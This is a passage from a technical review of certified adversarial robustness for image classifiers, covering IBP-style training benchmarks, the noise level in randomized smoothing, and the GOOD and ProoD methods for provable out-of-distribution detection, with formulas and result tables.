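| AD-CERT (2026) | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 | Melis and colleagues |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 | Melis and colleagues |

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues certified about 50% of test images at 2/255 and 32% at 8/255 with their more compute-intensive solver. The best ReLU results in the table are 15 points higher than theirs at 2/255 but only about 4 points higher at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues say progress at the larger radius has stalled. When they tuned every method equally thoroughly, IBP and CROWN-IBP were still among the best choices at 8/255 for users who put clean accuracy first.

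A table with one row per method also hides the trade-off, because each method can produce many networks with different balances of clean and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 trials of each method on each benchmark and kept the settings on the Pareto front, where neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. At 2/255, their search improved SABR by more than one point on both measures. It also raised the clean accuracy of CROWN-IBP by nearly six points over the best published results. Some of the apparent progress since 2018 therefore comes from better tuning of the newer methods.

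Differences of a point or less between rows mean little. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist at 2/255 with their own teacher and software, it certified 59.80% of images instead of the published 64.60%. The figures are probably also too high overall, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the same test images they use for their reported results. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search with a separate set of images for tuning, the resulting fronts were worse in every case.

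### The noise level in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing has a similar trade-off, which the developer sets through the noise level $\sigma$. The certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, where $p_A$ is the probability of the top class, so doubling $\sigma$ would double the radius if $p_A$ stayed the same. But more noise makes the image harder for the base classifier to classify, so $p_A$ falls.

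Two hypothetical images illustrate the effect. The easy one has a top-class probability of 0.99 at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 0.90 at $\sigma = 0.5$, so its certified radius grows from 0.58 to 0.64. The hard one's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.55, and its radius shrinks from 0.21 to 0.06. At $\sigma = 1$, its probability might drop below one half, and the smoothed classifier would then abstain or return a wrong class. Low noise also limits the radius, because the number of samples caps it at about $4\sigma$, or 1 at $\sigma = 0.25$, even for the easiest image.

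Cohen and colleagues observed this trade-off in smoothed ImageNet classifiers. High noise gave certificates at large radii, where low noise gave none, but it lowered clean accuracy and accuracy at small radii. Newer variants still require choosing a noise level. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) plots a separate curve of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for each of four noise levels, from 0.12 to 1.00.

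The smoothed classifier loses accuracy because its base classifier has to classify images with heavy noise added. A loose bound cannot explain the loss, because no one can prove a larger radius from $p_A$ alone.

### Dividing the price among data, bounds and architecture

Mao and colleagues used the same architecture throughout, so their results for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 show roughly how much clean accuracy is lost at each step. At 2/255, moving from ordinary to adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points, and moving from there to MTL-IBP, which produces networks that a verifier can handle, lowers it by another 9.9. At 8/255, the two steps lower it by 12.6 and 24.4 points. The second step accounts for most of the loss at both radii.

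At 8/255, this second step adds almost no measurable robustness. The adversarially trained network classifies 35.93% of attacked images correctly and the MTL-IBP network 36.02%. A stronger attack might lower the figure for the adversarially trained network, but under these attacks the 24.4-point loss in accuracy yields only the proof of robustness.

A better verifier would recover little of this. At 8/255, MTL-IBP certifies 35.41% of images, and even a perfect verifier could add no more than 0.6 points. At 2/255, it could add at most 3.3 points. Loose bounds reduce accuracy mainly during training, by pushing the network towards functions simple enough to bound.

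The accuracy lost through adversarial training is the closest available estimate of the loss that is unavoidable on the data, but it could be too high or too low. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that part of the loss comes from poor generalization, which more data or better training might fix. But adversarially trained networks still misclassify most attacked images at 8/255, and making them more robust could lower clean accuracy further.

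The effect of architecture depends on the radius. At 8/255, SortNet has about the same clean accuracy as MTL-IBP, and its certified accuracy is 5 points higher. At 2/255, it is well behind on both measures. SortNet changes both the ReLU architecture and the bounding method, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at the larger radius. If so, closing the gap to SortNet would require a change of architecture, not just better training losses.

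## The view that low confidence on unrelated inputs can be certified at little cost

The accuracy losses described so far arise when a network has to keep the right label around images it must tell apart. Bitterwolf and colleagues instead sought to prove that confidence stays low throughout the perturbation ball around images that belong to no class. Their training method is called GOOD, for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers they trained with it has a clean accuracy of 90.1%, the same as the network reaches with ordinary training.

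### Training on images to reject

GOOD builds on two earlier methods that also show the network unrelated images during training. The simpler one is outlier exposure, from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. It adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{\kappa}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \Bigl(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z_j)\Bigr).$$

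Here $L$ is the cross-entropy on a labelled in-distribution image $x_i$, $z_j$ is an unrelated image, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the second term. With ten classes, the expression in brackets is smallest, at 2.30, when every class gets a probability of 10%. If one class gets 91% and the others 1% each, it is 4.15.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their unrelated images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web. They fine-tuned trained classifiers for ten passes over the data, with a weight chosen so that the effect on accuracy was negligible. On several collections of unrelated images that the network had not seen, the average AUC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. The unrelated images used for training have to be real and varied. When the researchers used pictures distorted with noise instead, the classifier learned to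 recognize the noise and became no better at detecting anything else.

Outlier exposure lowers confidence on the unrelated images used in training, but not on slightly perturbed versions of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way and measured an AUC of 92.4% against CIFAR-100. After an attack within a radius of 0.01, the AUC was 11.0%, slightly worse than the 13.0% of a network trained without unrelated images.

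The second method attacks the unrelated images during training. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost any input to a ReLU network, multiplying the input by a large enough number brings the confidence as close to 100% as one likes. Real images have bounded pixel values, so the theorem does not directly apply to them, but it shows that nothing in the architecture makes confidence fall as inputs get stranger. Their remedy, Adversarial Confidence Enhanced Training or ACET, replaces the second term of the loss with its worst case in the ball:

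$$\frac{\kappa}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ \max_{z' \in B(z_j)} \log \mathrm{Conf}(z').$$

The first tests of ACET used noise images and a radius of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, training on the noise images without attacking them, a method called CEDA, lowered the mean confidence on noise to 10%, but an attack raised it to 98.5%. With ACET, the mean confidence under attack was only 11.2%. Test error with ACET was 8.44%, against 8.87% for ordinary training. Training on noise did not help the model tell CIFAR-10 from other photographs, though. The AUC against CIFAR-100 was 85.2% with ACET and 85.6% without. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore retrained ACET on Tiny Images for their own comparison.

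ACET gives no proof because each training step only approximates the maximum in the loss, using a 40-step gradient attack. Meinke and colleagues report that another team ran a state-of-the-art verifier on a trained ACET network. The resulting guarantees were significantly weaker than GOOD's.

One earlier method, Certified Certain Uncertainty by Meinke and Hein, did come with a proof. It combines a classifier with estimates of how densely the training data cover each region, which guarantees low confidence far from that data. But the guarantees use the method's own distance measure, and when Bitterwolf and colleagues converted them to $l_\infty$ balls, the bounds were useless even around uniform noise.

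### From logit differences to a cap on confidence

GOOD's certificate rests on the fact that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Dividing the numerator and denominator of $p_k$ by $\exp f_k$ gives

$$p_k(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-(f_k(x) - f_l(x))}}.$$

The probability of class $k$ can be high only if $f_k$ is well above every other logit. Capping that probability throughout a ball requires an upper bound on each difference $f_k - f_l$.

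Interval bound propagation supplies a lower bound $\underline{h}$ and an upper bound $\overline{h}$ for the neurons of the last hidden layer. Each logit is a weighted sum of these neurons, $f_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$. Bitterwolf and colleagues subtract the two sets of weights first and apply interval arithmetic afterwards:

$$D_{kl} = (w_k - w_l)^{+}\cdot\overline{h} \;+\; (w_k - w_l)^{-}\cdot\underline{h} \;+\; b_k - b_l.$$

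Subtracting two logits before bounding them can give a tighter bound on their difference than bounding each one separately. Suppose a single neuron $h$ ranges from 0 to 1, and the two logits are $f_1 = 3h$ and $f_2 = 2h$. Bounding them separately allows $f_1 = 3$ and $f_2 = 0$, a difference of 3. Subtracting first gives $f_1 - f_2 = h$, which is at most 1.

Since $f_k - f_l \le D_{kl}$ everywhere in the ball, every term of the sum in the denominator is at least $e^{-D_{kl}}$. Hence

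$$\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{Conf}(x') \;\le\; \max_{k}\ \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l\neq k} e^{-D_{kl}}}.$$

With ten classes there are 90 differences to bound. If all of them are at most $c$, the confidence is at most $1/(1 + 9e^{-c})$, which is 0.10 for $c = 0$, 0.23 for $c = 1$ and 0.69 for $c = 3$. To guarantee a confidence below 50%, $c$ has to be below $\log 9$, or about 2.2. A bound of 0.97 on every difference would give the 22.7% certified for the chimpanzee photograph.

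The inequality holds for any ReLU network and any image, whether or not the image was in the training set. In an ordinary network the $D_{kl}$ are so large that the cap is practically 100%, but GOOD's training makes them small.

### A loss that training can minimize

Minimizing the cap directly fails numerically because the $D_{kl}$ are enormous at the start of training, so Bitterwolf and colleagues simplify it. Let $G$ be the largest of all the $D_{kl}$. Every term in the denominator is at least $e^{-G}$, so the confidence is at most $e^{G}/K$. For ten classes and $G = 1$, this gives 27%, compared with 23% from the original cap. For $G = 3$ it gives 200%, which is useless as a bound on a probability, but minimizing $G$ still moves the network toward lower confidence. They use the simplified version only in training and compute their reported guarantees with the original, tighter cap.

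$G$ itself can still be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss, so they damp it:

$$L_{\mathrm{CUB}}(z;\epsilon) = \log\Bigl(\frac{G^2}{2} + 1\Bigr).$$

A $G$ of 1,000 contributes 13.1 to the loss, a $G$ of 10 contributes 3.9, and a $G$ of 1 contributes 0.41. For large $G$ the slope is about $2/G$, so a very loose bound doesn't overwhelm the classification loss. The slope is steepest near $G = 1.4$, in the range where the bound begins to limit confidence meaningfully.

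The complete loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i) + \frac{\kappa}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L_{\mathrm{CUB}}(z_j;\epsilon).$$

The in-distribution images enter through ordinary cross-entropy. Interval bounds appear only in the term for unrelated images.

Training is still delicate, because the network collapses to uniform predictions on every input and never recovers if the second term is at full strength from the start. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the researchers started with a network trained by CEDA and trained it further for 900 passes over the in-distribution data. They raised the radius to its target over roughly the first 200 passes and the weight $\kappa$ over the first 300.

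### Dogs among the unrelated images

The training out-distribution consisted of 50 million pictures from Tiny Images. Both CIFAR datasets are subsets of that collection, so Bitterwolf and colleagues removed their images, but they could not remove all the remaining pictures of dogs and trucks. The model is therefore trained to give high confidence on one photograph of a dog while keeping its confidence provably low everywhere near another.

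Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what such overlap does to outlier exposure. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that an image $x$ in the training mix comes from the in-distribution source. The ideal classifier under the outlier exposure loss then assigns class $y$ the probability

$$p_y(x) = q(x)\,p(y \mid x, \text{in}) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K},$$

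where $p(y \mid x, \text{in})$ is the probability of the class given that the image is in-distribution. An obvious dog that could equally well have come from either source gets $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.05 = 55\%$. "Dog" is still the top class, so the prediction is correct and accuracy does not suffer. Only the confidence falls, and with it the ability to tell this image from a chimpanzee.

GOOD's loss penalizes confidence more heavily on the same image. Even with a radius of zero, where $G$ is the gap between the largest and smallest logits, the sum of the two loss terms is smallest at a gap of about 1.3, which corresponds to a confidence of 29%. With a positive radius, confidence must also be low on the neighbouring images, some of which may look just like CIFAR-10 dogs.

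The researchers enforce the bound only on the images where it is easiest to meet. In each training batch of 128 unrelated images, they compute $L_{\mathrm{CUB}}$ at the full radius and sort the images by it. For GOOD-80, the 102 images with the lowest values keep this loss. The other 26 get $L_{\mathrm{CUB}}(z;0)$, which penalizes high confidence at the image itself and guarantees nothing around it. No one has to label the overlapping images by hand. In a batch printed from a CIFAR-10 run, the exempted images included pictures of objects from CIFAR-10 classes. GOOD-100 enforces the bound on every unrelated image, and GOOD-0 enforces it on none, so GOOD-0 closely resembles outlier exposure.

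The quantile reduces the conflict, but the method still depends on its training images. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey that singles out GOOD for its guarantees, notes that such methods depend heavily on the quality of the auxiliary outlier data.

### Results on digits, house numbers and photographs

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained classifiers for three tasks, always with Tiny Images as the training out-distribution, and tested them on unrelated images from other collections. The attacks used to compute the adversarial AUC ran for 500 steps from five starting points.

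The house numbers gave the best results. At a radius of 0.03, GOOD-100 had a clean accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for ordinary training. Its guaranteed AUC was 97.3% against CIFAR-100, 98.1% against CIFAR-10, 98.9% against photographs of classrooms and 99.8% against uniform noise. In an additional test against smoothed noise, the guaranteed AUC was much lower, at 73.5%. The researchers suggest that the network separates house numbers from smoothed noise poorly because both lack fine detail.

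For MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the radius was 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white. GOOD-100's accuracy was 98.7%, against 99.4% for ordinary training, so its error rate was about twice as high. Its guaranteed AUC was 99.4% against grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, 78.0% against pictures of clothing, and only 3.3% against handwritten letters. Without perturbations, however, GOOD-100 separated letters from digits with an AUC of 99.0%, and its mean confidence on letters was 27.1%, compared with 91.5% for the ordinary network. The certificates guarantee almost nothing for letters because the proven upper bound on confidence averaged 99.2%. Even a perfect proof could not have shown much robustness, since attacks lowered the AUC to 53.8%.

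CIFAR-10 is the hardest of the three tasks because many of the unrelated photographs resemble its classes. The table gives results in percent against CIFAR-100, at a radius of 0.01.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
| ACET | 89.3 | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0 |
| GOOD-0 | 89.8 | 92.9 | 22.5 | 0 |
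| GOOD-40 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 38.2 | 24.8 |
| GOOD-80 | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD-90 | 90.2 | 81.7 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| GOOD-100 | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

GOOD-80 is provably more robust than outlier exposure on these images. No attack can lower its AUC below 42.3%, while an attack has lowered the AUC of outlier exposure to 11.0%. By the same comparison, GOOD-80 is also more robust on the other CIFAR-10 test sets, with guaranteed AUCs of 38.0% against house numbers, 55.2% against classrooms and 95.3% against uniform noise.

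The comparison with ACET is less clear. Its adversarial AUC of 74.5% is far above the 48.2% of GOOD-80, but it is only an upper limit on the worst case, and stronger attacks later broke other networks trained this way. ACET's advantage also disappeared at a radius of 0.03, three times the one used in training, where its adversarial AUC fell to 34.5% and GOOD-80's fell to 36.0%, with 32.6% guaranteed.

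### Why this proof costs less than a proof of the label

Bitterwolf and colleagues compare the accuracy of their GOOD-80 model with that of classifiers trained with IBP to keep the correct label under perturbation. On CIFAR-10, they cite a clean accuracy of 71.2% at a radius of 2/255 for the networks of Gowal and colleagues, while GOOD-80 reaches 90.1% at a slightly larger radius. On house numbers, the IBP classifier reaches 85.2% at a radius of 0.01, and GOOD-80 reaches 96.3% at 0.03. Later methods for training classifiers to keep the correct label have raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 to almost 82%, cutting the gap there by more than half.

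The comparison shows that certifying low confidence on unrelated inputs reduces accuracy much less than certifying the classification of ordinary inputs, not that GOOD is a better way to obtain the same guarantee. GOOD-80 comes with no proof about photographs of dogs, and a barely visible change to one may well make the model classify it as a truck. The accuracy losses differ because the two proofs need tight bounds in different places.

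Certifying a label requires tight bounds around the in-distribution images. Training for tight bounds therefore simplifies the function where accuracy depends on its detail, such as at the boundary between cats and dogs.

To certify low confidence, the bounds have to be tight around the unrelated images, where the ideal output is constant, and interval bounds are exact for constant functions. If the input to a ReLU neuron ranges from $-0.8$ to $-0.1$ over the ball around an image of a chimpanzee, the neuron outputs exactly 0 throughout the ball. If the same holds for the whole layer, later layers receive fixed numbers, every $D_{kl}$ equals the true difference between the logits, and equal logits give a confidence cap of exactly 10%. Around a photograph of a dog, the same neurons may be active and their bounds may be arbitrarily loose, because GOOD's loss contains no bound there. Clean accuracy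 depends only on which logit is largest at the in-distribution images, so a constant output around unrelated images does not move the boundary between cats and dogs.

This argument needs the two kinds of image to be separable, and it can fail in several ways:

- The training out-distribution may contain in-distribution images, like the dogs in Tiny Images.
- The ball may reach from an unrelated image to one that belongs to the task. Hein and colleagues had pointed out this danger for ACET and avoided it by training on noise. With a radius of 0.3, some handwritten letters are probably close enough to digits for it to matter.
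- The images may have features in common even when they are far apart. A chimpanzee has fur and eyes, and so does a dog. Neurons that respond to fur cannot be off for one and on for the other, so training has to weaken their influence on the logits everywhere.

The confidence figures fit this account. On the house numbers, which have little in common with most photographs, GOOD-100's mean confidence on in-distribution test images is 91.5%, down from 97.7% with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, mean confidence falls from 95.1% with ordinary training to 64.1% with GOOD-80, and the shared features and overlapping images also lower it.

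### Costs that clean accuracy does not register

Certifying low confidence on unrelated inputs reduces clean accuracy only slightly within one architecture. The ordinary networks are an imperfect baseline because they trained for 420 passes without the head start given to the GOOD networks for photographs. GOOD-0 is closer in method to GOOD-100, which is 0.8 points less accurate than GOOD-0 on MNIST, 0.7 points less accurate on house numbers, and no less accurate on CIFAR-10. Accuracy varies between 88.5% and 90.4% across the CIFAR-10 quantiles without any trend, so differences of a point there are probably due to chance.

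Accuracy is a weak test, however, because it depends only on which class ranks first and not on confidence. On CIFAR-10, GOOD's AUC for detecting unperturbed CIFAR-100 images falls steadily as the bound covers more images, from 92.9% for GOOD-0 to 70.0% for GOOD-100. That is well below the 84.3% from ordinary training, which uses no unrelated images. GOOD-80, which Bitterwolf and colleagues consider the best compromise, reaches 85.6%, only slightly better than ordinary training and about seven points worse than outlier exposure.

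GOOD-80 also becomes underconfident on the images it is supposed to accept. It classifies 90.1% of them correctly, but its mean confidence is 64.1%. A system that rejected every prediction below 50% confidence would probably reject many photographs that the classifier labels correctly. The proven upper bound on confidence for CIFAR-100 images averages 64.4%, about the same as the average confidence on CIFAR-10 images, which explains why the guaranteed AUC is below one half.

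The method also requires a shallow network. The CIFAR-10 classifier has five convolutional and three fully connected layers, because interval bounds become too loose in deeper networks. Meinke and colleagues, who include the inventors of GOOD, later criticized the method for this. They describe its accuracy of about 91% on CIFAR-10 as far from the state of the art and add that the network, despite its few layers, needs more memory than a ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers. They also found that training was hard to stabilize and that the method could not scale to ImageNet. The number of logit differences grows with the square of the number of classes, from 90 for ten classes to almost a million for a thousand.

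Ordinary training reaches only 90.1% accuracy because it also uses a network small enough for GOOD. A developer who would otherwise use a deeper, more accurate network loses accuracy by switching to GOOD. Meinke and colleagues moved the proof into a second network to avoid that loss.

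## The view that detection and classification belong in separate networks

Meinke and colleagues use an ordinary deep network to classify inputs and a small second network, the detector, to estimate whether an input belongs to the task. Only the detector needs a certificate, so the classifier doesn't have to be shallow like GOOD's. They call the combination ProoD, short for Provable out-of-Distribution detector. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 94.99%, against 95.01% for the same classifier architecture with ordinary training.

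This near-tie follows almost entirely from the formula that joins the two networks, so it is weak evidence that certification sacrifices little accuracy. ProoD's tradeoff has to be judged by the strength of its guarantees.

### One probability from two networks

Let $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ be the detector's estimate that $x$ is in-distribution, and $p(y \mid x, \text{in})$ the classifier's probability for class $y$ if it is. If the input is unrelated, every class gets $1/K$, so the joint probability has the same form as that of the ideal outlier exposure classifier:

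$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, \text{in})\,p(\text{in} \mid x) + \frac{1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)}{K}.$$

Suppose a ten-class classifier gives "dog" a probability of 99%. If the detector estimates a probability of 0.9 that the input is in-distribution, the joint probability of "dog" is $0.891 + 0.01$, or about 90%. If the estimate is 0.1, it is $0.099 + 0.09$, or about 19%.

The mixture never changes which class comes first. Subtracting the joint probabilities of two classes removes the second term:

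$$p(y \mid x) - p(y' \mid x) = p(\text{in} \mid x)\,\bigl(p(y \mid x, \text{in}) - p(y' \mid x, \text{in})\bigr).$$

The detector's estimate comes from a logistic function and is always above zero, so the difference between any two class probabilities keeps its sign and the predicted class stays the same. Even a detector that returned random positive numbers would leave clean accuracy unchanged and would only make the confidence scores unreliable.

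Now let an attacker move $x$ anywhere in its perturbation ball $B$. The classifier has no certificate, so the bound has to allow for the worst case, in which the attacker drives its confidence to 100%. Replacing $p(y \mid x, \text{in})$ by 1 gives

$$\max_{x' \in B}\, p(y \mid x') \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{x' \in B}\, p(\text{in} \mid x') + \frac{1}{K}.$$

If interval bounds prove that the detector's estimate stays at or below 0.3 throughout the ball, then with ten classes the confidence stays at or below $0.27 + 0.1 = 0.37$. This bound does not depend on the classifier, which can therefore have any architecture and depth. ProoD also needs only one bound, however many classes there are, while GOOD has to bound every logit difference.

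### A detector with bounds on one side

The detector is a network $g$ with a single output, which the logistic function turns into a probability, $p(\text{in} \mid x) = 1/(1 + e^{-g(x)})$. For in-distribution images $x_r$ and unrelated images $z_s$, Meinke and colleagues minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\log\bigl(1 + e^{-g(x_r)}\bigr) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M}\log\bigl(1 + e^{\overline{g}(z_s)}\bigr),$$

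where $\overline{g}(z_s)$ is the IBP upper bound on $g$ over the ball around $z_s$. An unrelated image with an upper bound of 2 adds 2.13 to its sum, and one with an upper bound of $-2$ adds only 0.13.

The loss uses the proven worst-case score for out-of-distribution images but only the actual score for in-distribution images. No certificate therefore rules out an attack that makes the detector reject an in-distribution image, such as a photograph of a dog.

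Meinke and colleagues also force all the weights of the output layer to be negative. The neurons $h_j$ of the last hidden layer pass through a ReLU and cannot fall below zero, so

$$g(x) = b - \sum_j |w_j|\,h_j(x), \qquad \overline{g}(x) = b - \sum_j |w_j|\,\underline{h}_j(x),$$

where $\underline{h}_j$ is the IBP lower bound on neuron $j$. Each active neuron counts as evidence that the input is unrelated, and the highest possible score is the bias $b$. Take a bias of 3 and two hidden neurons with weights $-2$ and $-1$. If their lower bounds over the ball are 1.5 and 0.85, the upper bound on the score is $3 - 3 - 0.85 = -0.85$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.30.

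To certify a rejection, the detector therefore needs neurons that provably stay on throughout the ball. In GOOD, by contrast, neurons that stay off make the output constant and the bound tight. Because of the sign constraint, no image could get a positive score with a bias of zero, so Meinke and colleagues initialize the bias at 3.

For the CIFAR tasks, the detector has three convolutional and two fully connected layers and takes up 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for a GOOD network. Meinke and colleagues tried ten architectures with five to eight layers and found no relation between size and the strength of the guarantees. As with GOOD, they raise the radius and the weight of the second term gradually from zero, but they describe the training as very stable. They trained for 1,000 passes over the data, which took about 16 hours on one graphics card, though they report that 100 passes would have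 been enough. Training the much larger classifier took under four and a half hours.

### Fitting a classifier to a fixed detector

Meinke and colleagues train the detector first and then freeze it, so that later training cannot weaken its guarantees. They then train the classifier by applying the outlier exposure loss to the joint probability instead of the classifier's own. The loss favors a high joint probability for the true class on in-distribution images, and joint probabilities all close to $1/K$ on unrelated images. They call the procedure semi-joint training because only the classifier changes at this stage.

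Either network can keep the joint confidence low when the other fails. If the detector wrongly gives an unaltered chimpanzee photograph a 0.9 probability of being in-distribution, a classifier trained with outlier exposure might still give its top class only 12%, so the joint confidence is also about 12%. If an attacker raises the classifier's confidence to 100%, the joint confidence stays low only if the certified detector's probability is low. Meinke and colleagues call this redundancy the key idea of the method.

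A simpler variant, ProoD-S, attaches the detector to a finished classifier without retraining it. In a test on a classifier trained with outlier exposure, accuracy stayed the same, as the formula implies, and detection of unperturbed images barely changed. The guarantees were somewhat weaker than after semi-joint training. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the guaranteed AUC was 44.7% instead of 46.1%. The gap was wider on Restricted ImageNet, a set of high-resolution photographs of nine types of animals, where the guaranteed AUC against flowers was 50.1% instead of 57.5%. When retraining a deployed model is impractical, this is still a large gain over having no guarantee. The finished classifier can even be one trained to resist attacks on its own task.

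Semi-joint training probably gives stronger guarantees because it makes the classifier more confident on in-distribution images. If the detector gives a dog photograph only a 0.7 probability of being in-distribution, the joint probability can approach its maximum only when the classifier is nearly certain the image shows a dog, and the loss keeps falling as the classifier gets closer to certainty. The classifier's confidence hardly affects the loss on unrelated images that the detector already scores low.

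### What the bias shift buys and costs

The detector's loss weights in-distribution and unrelated images equally, as if half of all inputs were unrelated, and uses the worst-case loss for each unrelated image. A detector trained this way gives low scores to many in-distribution images too. If it gives a dog photograph a score of 0.5, the photograph's joint confidence cannot exceed 55%, however certain the classifier is. This training usually gives good guarantees, but it can harm the detection of unperturbed images.

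Meinke and colleagues correct for this by adding a constant $\Delta$ to the detector's output before they train the classifier, which multiplies the estimated odds that an input is in-distribution by $e^{\Delta}$. If the detector's estimates were right for an even mix of in-distribution and unrelated inputs, a shift of 3 would make them right for a mix with about 20 in-distribution inputs for every unrelated one. A user who knew how often unrelated inputs turn up could choose $\Delta$ to match.

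In the example with a certified maximum of 0.3, the odds are $0.3/0.7 = 0.43$. A shift of 3 multiplies them by 20.1, to 8.6, which is a probability of 0.90. This weakens the guarantee by raising the cap on confidence from 0.37 to about 0.91.

A higher cap would not lower the guaranteed AUC if the scores of all in-distribution images rose with it. The table shows two dog photographs that the detector scores at 0.6 before the shift. The classifier is 99% confident about one and 90% confident about the other.

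| | No shift | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's probability for both dogs | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Joint confidence, classifier at 99% | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Joint confidence, classifier at 90% | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Cap for the unrelated image | 0.37 | 0.91 |

Without the shift, both dogs are guaranteed to outrank the unrelated image, but with it only the first is. The shift adds the same constant to every detector score, so it doesn't change their order. The second dog loses its guarantee because the cap allows for a fully fooled classifier, while a real dog gets only the classifier's actual confidence. As $\Delta$ grows, every cap approaches 100% and the guaranteed AUC goes to zero.

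In return, the detector does better on unperturbed images. It now gives the dog image 0.95 instead of 0.5, so the confidence for that image can reach 96% instead of 55%. The confidence for the unaltered chimpanzee image stays near 12% because the classifier keeps it low.

The shift $\Delta$ therefore trades guaranteed robustness for clean detection, and it has to be fixed before training. The loss falls as confidence on in-distribution images rises, so a learned $\Delta$ would keep growing until ProoD was an ordinary outlier exposure classifier without guarantees. Meinke and colleagues trained a classifier with each whole-number shift from 0 to 6 and compared them on images from the training out-distribution. Among those that detected unperturbed images better than outlier exposure, they kept the one with the highest guaranteed AUC. If none did, they kept the one with the highest clean AUC.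 This gave shifts of 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for Restricted ImageNet, which are equivalent to assuming about 20, 148 and 55 in-distribution images for every unrelated one.

### Results on three tasks

The two CIFAR tasks used OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as the training out-distribution because the creators of Tiny Images had withdrawn that dataset over offensive class labels. The Restricted ImageNet task used the rest of ImageNet. The classifiers were standard residual networks with 18 layers for CIFAR and 50 for Restricted ImageNet.

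| Clean accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.01 | 94.91 | 94.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.38 | 77.25 | 77.16 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 96.34 | 97.10 | 97.25 |

GOOD-80, retrained on OpenImages, reached 87.39% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, Meinke and colleagues could not get a GOOD network above 25%.

The next table gives AUCs in percent at an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.01. "Detector alone" means the score is the detector's probability instead of the joint confidence.

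| Task | Unrelated images | Outlier exposure, clean | ProoD, clean | ProoD, guaranteed | Detector alone, clean | Detector alone, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 46.1 | 62.9 | 57.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 97.3 | 98.3 | 53.3 | 72.6 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 100.0 | 100.0 | 58.3 | 78.1 | 71.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed noise | 99.9 | 99.9 | 38.2 | 59.2 | 49.7 |
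| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.4 | 76.6 | 17.3 | 56.1 | 52.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 92.3 | 91.5 | 19.7 | 61.0 | 58.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 100.0 | 100.0 | 22.5 | 70.4 | 66.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed noise | 99.5 | 98.9 | 9.0 | 29.6 | 26.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9 | 96.9 | 57.5 | 81.5 | 76.8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 99.7 | 99.8 | 67.4 | 92.8 | 89.3 |
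| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 99.9 | 99.9 | 65.7 | 90.7 | 86.9 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Smoothed noise | 98.0 | 98.6 | 52.7 | 81.0 | 74.0 |

On unperturbed images, ProoD is never more than 1.3 points behind outlier exposure and is sometimes slightly ahead. Meinke and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment five times, with Tiny Images as the training out-distribution, and found no significant difference between the two methods. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) gives similar figures for a ProoD model on CIFAR-10: an accuracy of 95.46% and a clean AUC of 98.72% averaged over several collections.

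Attacks lowered the AUC of outlier exposure to 2.7% or less in all twelve comparisons. ProoD's lowest guaranteed AUC is 9.0%, so it is provably more robust than outlier exposure on every collection in the table. This is a weak standard, though, and six of the eight guaranteed AUCs for the CIFAR tasks are below one half. The guarantees are not useful for the false positive rate at 95%.

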